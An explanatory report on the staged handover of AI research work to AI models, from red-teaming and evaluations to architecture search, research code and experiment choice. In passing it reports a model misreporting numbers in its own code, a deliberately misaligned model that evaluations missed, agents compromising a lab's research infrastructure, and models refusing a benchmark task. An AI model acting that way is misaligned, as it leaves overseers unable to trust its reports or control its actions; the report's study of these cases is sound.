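Trials with people sometimes give different results from automated tests. Claude Opus 4.6 outscored Opus 4.5 on a set of biology tasks, but in a trial where people worked with the models, it was slightly less helpful and led to critical errors slightly more often. The trial is a more direct test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

When a model's abilities exceed what its tests can measure, developers may have to rely mostly on people's opinions. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of Anthropic's thresholds on short research tasks. To decide whether it could replace a junior researcher, the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought it could with current or near-future tools, though some thought sufficiently powerful tools would change this. The sample was small and the employees had a stake in the result,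 but they had used the model on the long, messy projects that the tests leave out.

People also still catch problems by reading runs slowly. Peralice first skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and thought the grader was faulty, because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

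Outside reviewers worry that the audits may miss problems. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, agreed that catastrophic harm was very unlikely. But it thought the model might have further undetected problematic behaviours, and recommended a deeper study of how the model responds to tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

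In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. By then, Petri had been part of every Claude alignment assessment for a year, but Anthropic evidently still needed to learn from accidents.

### Dates of the handover

Meta used Rainbow Teaming to write some of the safety prompts for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Models had started grading evaluations earlier. Meta used a version of GPT-3 to judge whether Llama 2's answers were truthful. Anthropic first reported using auditing agents for a released model in the Claude 4 system card.

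| | Automated red-teaming | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | February 2022, questions for DeepMind's chatbot | December 2022, model-written evaluations |
| First production use | July 2024, Llama 3.1 | July 2023 for grading, Llama 2; May 2025 for whole audits, Claude 4 |
| Majority use | No published figure | No published figure |

People still decide which behaviours to test for and whether the results justify a release.

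## Searching for architectures and hyperparameters

Developers also use test scores much earlier, to choose a model's design. The design includes the architecture, such as the number and width of the network's layers, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that aren't learned during training. An important one is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Search programs began to take over these choices around 2012, long before language models could write useful code. People later took back some of the work for the largest models, and language models are now taking it over in a different way.

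### A search around the training run

Training searches for the weights that best fit the training data under a given design. Design search is a second search wrapped around the first:

best design = the *d* that gives the lowest L_val(ŵ(*d*))

ŵ(*d*) = the weights *w* that give the lowest L_train(*w*, *d*)

Here *d* is a design, ŵ(*d*) is the set of weights that training finds for it, L_train is the error on the training data, and L_val is the error on data held back from training. The inner search is efficient because calculus gives the direction to move each weight. The outer search usually has no such guide, and the only sure way to judge a design is to train it.

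Trying every combination of settings takes too long. Ten settings with three possible values each make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At an hour per training run, testing them all on one chip would take almost seven years, and an eleventh setting would triple that. Researchers therefore relied on experience, or tried every combination of two or three settings and guessed values for the rest.

### Choosing the next trial

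Bayesian optimisation uses the trials so far to choose the next one. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. For any untried setting, it gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the settings already tried. The program then runs the setting with the highest expected improvement:

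expected improvement = σ[γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (best error so far − μ)/σ

Φ(γ) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of γ, and φ(γ) is the height of the curve at that point. Suppose the best error so far is 3.00. A setting close to the current best has a predicted error of 2.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02, so its expected improvement is about 0.022. A second setting in an unexplored region has a predicted error of 3.05 and an uncertainty of 0.15, so its expected improvement is about 0.038. The program tries the second one, even though it will probably be worse than the current best, because it might be much better.

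Snoek and colleagues used automated search to match or beat expert tuning on several kinds of model, including image networks. By 2017 Google was using similar methods in an internal service called Vizier, which its developers described as the company's de facto tool for tuning.

### Networks designed by a network

Bayesian optimisation works best with a short list of numerical settings, but an architecture is more like a sequence of variable length. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, the controller, to generate such sequences. For each layer of an image network, the controller chose a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters, with four options for each. That gives 64 possible configurations for each layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network.

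A program built each design, trained it, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-back images. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to above-average accuracy. After 12,800 designs, the method produced a network with an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, which was 0.09 percentage points better than the best comparable human design. The researchers had written the list of design options, and they tuned the best network's learning rate and a few other settings afterwards with an ordinary grid search.

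Zoph and Le's search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). That is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says two weeks, but the longer figure is probably more reliable because Zoph and Le, who ran the search, helped write the 2017 paper.

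Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation required by searching for one small building block on CIFAR-10 and then stacking copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. The resulting network, NASNet, was 1.2 points more accurate than the best published human design and needed 28% less computation. Google released it in November 2017. People still chose the overall layout and compiled the list of 13 operations the search could use from the literature.

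A third method tunes hyperparameters during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced population-based training, in which many copies of a network train side by side with different hyperparameters. From time to time, a copy that is doing badly takes on the weights and hyperparameters of a better one, then changes the hyperparameters slightly. This produces a schedule, such as a learning rate that starts high and falls, in the time of a single training run. Because the method selects for current performance, it can favor changes that help at first but hurt later. For example, cutting the learning rate early often lowers the error at once but slows later progress. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that the method can end up worse than a good schedule tuned by hand.

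### Random search comes close

It was less clear how much the search method contributed. Zoph and colleagues replaced the controller's choices with random ones and got only slightly worse results, which they took as a sign that the search space was well constructed.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared random search with other search methods more carefully. They picked designs at random and stopped training the poor ones early, so that most of the computation went to promising candidates. Random search had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method, and a perplexity of 56.4 on a language test, against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS, another leading method, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent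 papers that introduced new search methods and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

If random choices do nearly as well as a trained controller's, most of the design skill went into defining the search space, which people did. Programs had taken over the substantial work of running and comparing thousands of trials, but less of the judgement than the publicity implied.

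### People take back the largest runs

All these methods require training many candidates. By 2020 a single training run of the largest language models cost millions of dollars, so nobody could search at full size. Developers needed a way to predict the result of a large run from small ones.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied one in January 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and found that, with enough data, the error on unseen text closely followed a simple formula, or scaling law:

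L(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary. Doubling *N* multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Within a wide range, the choice between more layers and wider ones made little difference, which weakened the case for searching over such choices.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that also included the number of training tokens, *D*:

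L(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra computation into size. DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same amount of computation. Developers had spent two years building models that were too big for their data, a mistake that a full-scale search might have exposed sooner if anyone could have afforded one.

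Scaling laws help to choose the size of a model but not its learning rate, and the best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider. In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out rules that keep the best setting constant as width grows, by rescaling the starting weights and the size of the updates in each layer according to the layer's width. With the common Adam optimiser, for example, the rules reduce the learning rate of the inner layers in proportion to width, so a network 32 times wider uses 1/32 of the rate in those layers. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the final training run.

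OpenAI used this kind of prediction for GPT-4, forecasting the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A program can still run the small trials, but people fit the curve, decide whether to trust it so far beyond the data, and choose the one design to train at full size. This is the clearest case in the training pipeline of a handover that partly reversed.

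The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the field also shifted from image networks to language models. Controllers had mostly designed image networks, and there is no sign that one ever designed a leading language model from scratch. Automated search did contribute to some language models. In 2021 Google's Primer project evolved variations on the code of the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and found that squaring the output of a common activation function helped. NVIDIA used the squared function in Nemotron-4 340B. In September 2024 it also released a 51-billion-parameter model that a search program had derived from a larger Llama model by choosing versions of its blocks that needed less compute.

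### Language models rewrite the code

Because a language model edits the code itself, it can write new parts, while a controller can only combine the parts it is given. Chen, Dohan and So showed in February 2023 that this approach worked for small networks, using a method called EvoPrompting.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) made the approach well known. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

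1. It selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer and better ones.
3. The scoring program runs each new version, and the database stores the results for later rounds.

A task can involve hundreds or thousands of proposed changes, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. In the result most relevant to training, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication that Gemini uses. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken about a twentieth of that time. Google DeepMind says such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

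The new code computes the same product faster without changing Gemini's architecture, so a program can check and time it with little compute. A new architecture changes what the model learns, so judging it takes a training run.

### A thousand designs for attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took on that harder problem in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-Arch, searches for new forms of linear attention, a family of designs that process long texts with less computation than the Transformer's usual attention. One model proposes a design and writes the code, another trains it and fixes bugs, and a third writes up the lessons for the next round.

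The system tried 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers trained about 150 of those at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what Zoph and Le used.

At the largest size, the best of the five designs averaged 52.01 across 14 benchmarks, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The weakest of the five scored 51.11, below Mamba2. On average, the five beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but by only 0.29 points on new ones, so some of the gain came from fitting the benchmarks used in the search.

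The new designs also processed 18% to 32% less text per second in training than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, DeltaNet could have trained on at least a fifth more in the time the new designs took. The gains are real but small, and they might disappear in a comparison with equal computing resources.

Cheating is a risk here too, because a network that can see the word it is supposed to predict scores very well but is useless. ASI-Arch discards any design whose training error is more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that it leaks information. The rule is sensible, although it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

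### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch, in which a coding agent is allowed to edit only one file, the training script for a small language model. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), which applies the method to models of molecules, describes the loop. The agent looks at earlier results, makes one change, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text kept out of training. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. This allows about 100 trials overnight.

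Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). All of them also worked on a larger but still fairly small model, where together they cut training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. One improvement added a missing multiplier to a normalisation step. Karpathy had overlooked the omission in code he had already tuned carefully. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* points out that this was not a controlled study. Nobody ran a random search or a Bayesian optimiser for the same two days as a comparison.

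Others quickly built on the idea. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends a similar loop to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) trains the agent by reinforcement learning and stops unpromising runs early. It reports beating human experts on Karpathy's single-GPU benchmark, and proves that the search converges on the best result it can reach. The proof is less impressive than the benchmark result, because a random search over a finite set of designs would also find the best one if it never stopped.

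*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) starts from the concern that an agent that only adjusts numbers would add little to older tuning methods. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) partly eases this concern, because its controls attribute most of the gains to the architecture rather than to the training settings that the language model chose. But the language model's designs improved quickly and then stopped improving, and a conventional architecture search starting from that point found further gains. The older methods are therefore still useful, with a language model defining the set of options to search, as people used to do.

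### A team of sixteen agents

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) also set out to solve the problem of running out of ideas. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. A selection rule favoured agents whose recent proposals had worked, but gave a bonus to those with few turns so far, much as Bayesian optimisation balances good predictions against uncertainty. Two other agents reviewed each proposal before any training.

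The team had 80 turns and trained 63 designs, each with about 150 million parameters. The best one builds on Gated DeltaNet-2, an architecture designed by humans that keeps a summary of the text in a matrix and looks things up in it. One agent added a second memory, a vector that contributes the same context to every look-up. Two others refined it, but one of their changes, updating the matrix before the vector, made retrieval worse. Because of that result, a fourth agent reversed the order, which produced the winning design.

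| Test | Baseline, 150M | New design, 150M | Baseline, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

This is stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's because the researchers gave each design the same amount of computation. The new design still led at 1.3 billion parameters, but by a smaller margin on two of the three tests. The search was guided by a quick version of the retrieval test, which had exaggerated the gain even more, showing a rise from 29% to 50%.

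Performance also depended on how the team was set up. On the researchers' combined score, where the baseline is 0, the full team reached 1.04. Without the scientific backgrounds, it reached 0.54 and stopped improving after the 22nd turn. These figures appear to come from one run of each version, so luck may explain part of the difference. In another run, the agents aimed only to predict text better, which is also the only measure Autoresearch uses. They found a design that did much better on one of two prediction tests but worse on tests of common sense and retrieval.

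Even the larger models in these experiments took only about 7 × 10²⁰ operations each to train, roughly a thousandth of what the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed. The experiments also cover only two model sizes, which is too few to fit a scaling law and estimate whether the advantage would hold at larger scales.

### What reaches production

Leading developers keep most of their design work secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and size from its report on the model. Developers that release their weights have to reveal the architecture, but they rarely list the designs they rejected or say whether a person or a model proposed the one they chose.

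Google has disclosed the most. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, describes the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and lists "neural network building blocks" among the things it has advanced. The update names no change to Gemini's own design. One customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and improve the model's quality.

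The evidence is firmer for probes, small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe design and closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best achievable result. People still built the environment, ran a small search, worked out why the designs did worse on held-back data than on the measure the search was optimising, and then ran a larger search.

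Anthropic tests how far its models can speed up training code, but the results don't show what it uses in its own training runs. Leading developers may well have agents searching for architectures by now, since the public systems are easy to copy, but the public record doesn't confirm this.

### Dates of the handover

| | Narrow search methods | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | By 2012 for hyperparameters, Bayesian optimisation; 2016 for architectures, Zoph and Le's controller | February 2023, EvoPrompting |
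| First production use | 2017, NASNet for images; 2024, parts of NVIDIA's language models | None documented for the design of a leading model; by May 2025 for a faster operation in Gemini's training |
| Majority use | No published figure | No published figure |

People still decide what the search should optimise, how much it may change, and which design gets a full-size training run.

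## Writing research code, running experiments and choosing them

Most of the research behind a new model follows the same cycle as the design searches. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if its training data put easy problems before hard ones. Someone has to write code that sorts the problems, train small models with and without the sorting, keep the runs going, and decide what to test next. If the idea keeps working, someone has to approve it for the next full-size model.

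By late 2026, agents usually wrote the code and often looked after the experiments, while the ideas still tended to come from people. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal part of its agents' output. But it measured output in tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than a program, so this understates how much planning the agents did.

### Writing the code

The researcher describes the change to a coding agent, which finds the code that loads the training data, edits it and tests the result. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues put it above 90% in November. The rise since May may be smaller than it looks, because the news site The Decoder had already given a figure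 of over 90% in its headline about Anthropic's essay.

Engineers also merge far more code than they used to. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Simple arithmetic supports the warning. If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

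overall speed-up = 1 / (*c*/*s* + 1 − *c*)

If coding is half of the work, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job by about 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, the same kind of limit applies to the amount of code. The amount of code grew eightfold, so either the other work also got faster, engineers now write more code for each result, or coding used to be nearly the whole job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

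Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody had considered them worth that much time. Redwood Research guesses that productivity might less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

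Before the researcher's code change is merged, another Claude model checks it for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the extra check is worth having.

Claude does best when the goal is fixed in advance. With every release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the gain depends partly on how slow the code was to begin with. Developers have already tuned the code for their largest models, so improvements there are much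 harder to find. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix operation, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### Running the experiment

The next step is to train the small models, and runs often fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

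OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The August figure is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Running time includes failed attempts and duplicated work, so the figure shows how much people delegate, not how much agents achieve. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that it could be misread as three extra researchers per person.

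Without human help, coding agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The type of work made an even bigger difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). OpenAI's figures don't explain why. A plausible reason is that monitoring mostly involves noticing a fault, while serving code has to be correct and run fast on many chips.

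In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The trend in success rates is also somewhat uncertain. A model judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If researchers have learned to assign only tasks that suit agents, success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved.

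Researchers seem to value the agents' help. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. In August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then.

### Anthropic's automation index

OpenAI's figures cover the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Anthropic tried to measure the share of all its AI R&D that Claude does, including work in which Claude plays little part. IT之家 describes how the company built the index:

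1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks in model development from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did.
4. A separate Claude model gave each kind of work an automation level on Epoch AI's scale.

In August 2026, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February, and none was fully autonomous (AL5). Roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

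The sample comes from written records, so it probably misses some decisions that people make in conversation, which are the ones they are least likely to hand over. The jump from under 1% to 26% may partly reflect where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If Claude already did most of a task in February, needing slightly less direction by August would be enough to move the task across that line.

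Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, which has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation depends on the remaining work being as easy to hand over as the first quarter, which is doubtful if people have kept the hardest parts.

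### How much faster the models improve

Handing over more work doesn't necessarily make research faster. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 in a heavily redacted assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

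METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

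The estimate depends a good deal on the method and on which models are included. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal Anthropic models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos instead of a lasting change of pace.

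METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

These figures help with a dispute about how much more Anthropic's staff produce with AI. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. There was good reason to doubt the answers, since METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

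Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was also sceptical. It estimates that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. By that estimate, METR's finding is consistent with a speed-up not far from the one employees reported, which makes their answer seem more plausible. However, METR measured a later period, when staff had more capable models.

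Outsiders can't check much of this. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own estimate also differed between the public and private versions of its risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but it left readers with the impression of a much slower pace.

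The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

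### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose the sorted data helped the smallest model but made no difference to a larger one. The researcher could test a third size, try another order, or drop the idea. Researchers call the ability to make such choices well *research taste*. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about research taste.

Anthropic tested this ability on Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the session. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

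Claude Opus 4.5 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. These scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

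*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts under equal conditions. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The tested model then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The models and experts all use Claude Opus 4.8 as their coder, so differences in the results should come mostly from how well they choose experiments and interpret the outcomes.

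The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach the same score

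Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which means that if the best expert took the full 40 hours to reach a score, the model would reach it in about 17. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. It refused one of the eight tasks, and because only seven were left, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 refused the same task and had a multiplier of about 1.7. Its interval goes down to 0.76, so it may be no better than the experts.

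The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This may be because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours without improving the final result much. The three-month figure therefore reflects how quickly models are becoming more efficient researchers, and it exaggerates how quickly their discoveries are improving.

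TasteVal also gives the model a problem and a quick, reliable score. Opus 5.5 might test the sorting idea more efficiently than the researcher who had it, but the benchmark doesn't show whether the model would have picked a problem worth solving.

TASTE, a separate benchmark with a similar name, comes closer to that question. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, asked experienced researchers to rate them, and built 92 pairs in which one proposal was rated better than the other. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, while guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. Even so, models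 are evidently worse at judging proposals than at designing experiments for a given problem.

### A project run by agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a whole research project that a group of Claude agents had run. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The project had a clear measure of success:

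share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using $18,000 of computing power.

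The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the comparison isn't one of equal effort. The result is still impressive, because that time cost less than many companies would pay for the same amount of skilled human work. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, which is a serious limitation for research meant to make those models safer. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules that defined success. The agents then designed all the experiments, as in TasteVal.

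### Approving large runs and releases

If the sorted data keeps helping as the test models grow, somebody has to decide whether to use it in a full-size training run. A mistake could waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that people make these decisions at OpenAI, which describes humans as "still central to AI development".

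OpenAI's managers used this authority in July 2026, after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. On July 20 the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Some other research continued under stricter controls.

In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted it to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But they used more for other models, which offset about 85% of that drop, so the restriction hardly reduced the total amount of training.

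Less is public about Anthropic. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards Claude Opus 4.6 needed, but the company's automation figures don't show who approves large training runs. None of the work measured in those figures was fully autonomous, so a person was presumably involved in any approvals included, though that person may have relied heavily on Claude's analysis.

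### Dates of the handover

Claude wrote a small share of Anthropic's merged code before Claude Code, which dates the first documented production use of a model to write code to early 2025, some months before the August survey of the company's staff. The first demonstration of models running experiments was MLAgentBench, a set of tasks from Stanford researchers in which agents edited machine-learning code, ran it and used the results.

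| | Writing code | Running experiments | Choosing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | July 2021, Codex | October 2023, MLAgentBench | 2025, Wen and colleagues' test of predicting which ideas work; April 2026 for a whole project |
| First production use | By February 2025, Anthropic | By early 2026, Anthropic's investigations of failing training runs | None documented |
| Majority use | By May 2026, Anthropic | No published figure | No published figure |

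People still decide which problems are worth working on, which results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

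## Whether the handovers follow a consistent order

The dates for the six stages make it possible to test whether developers hand over work in a consistent order. The table lists nine kinds of work by the date each was first demonstrated with any kind of model. Where a narrow model came first, the date for general-purpose models follows in brackets. A question mark means that the date may be far off or covers only part of the work.

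| Work | First demonstration | First production use | Majority use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design search | By 2012? (February 2023) | 2017 (none documented) | No figure |
| AI feedback | June 2017 (December 2022) | 2022 (March 2023) | 2022 (no figure) |
| Filtering | 2019 (June 2023) | 2020 (April 2024) | 2020 (no figure) |
| Research code | July 2021? | By February 2025? | By May 2026 |
| Red-teaming | February 2022 | July 2024? | No figure |
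| Synthetic data | December 2022 | May 2023 | June 2024 |
| Evaluation writing | December 2022 | May 2025? | No figure |
| Choice of experiments | 2025? | None documented | None documented |
| Approval | Not handed over | Not handed over | Not handed over |

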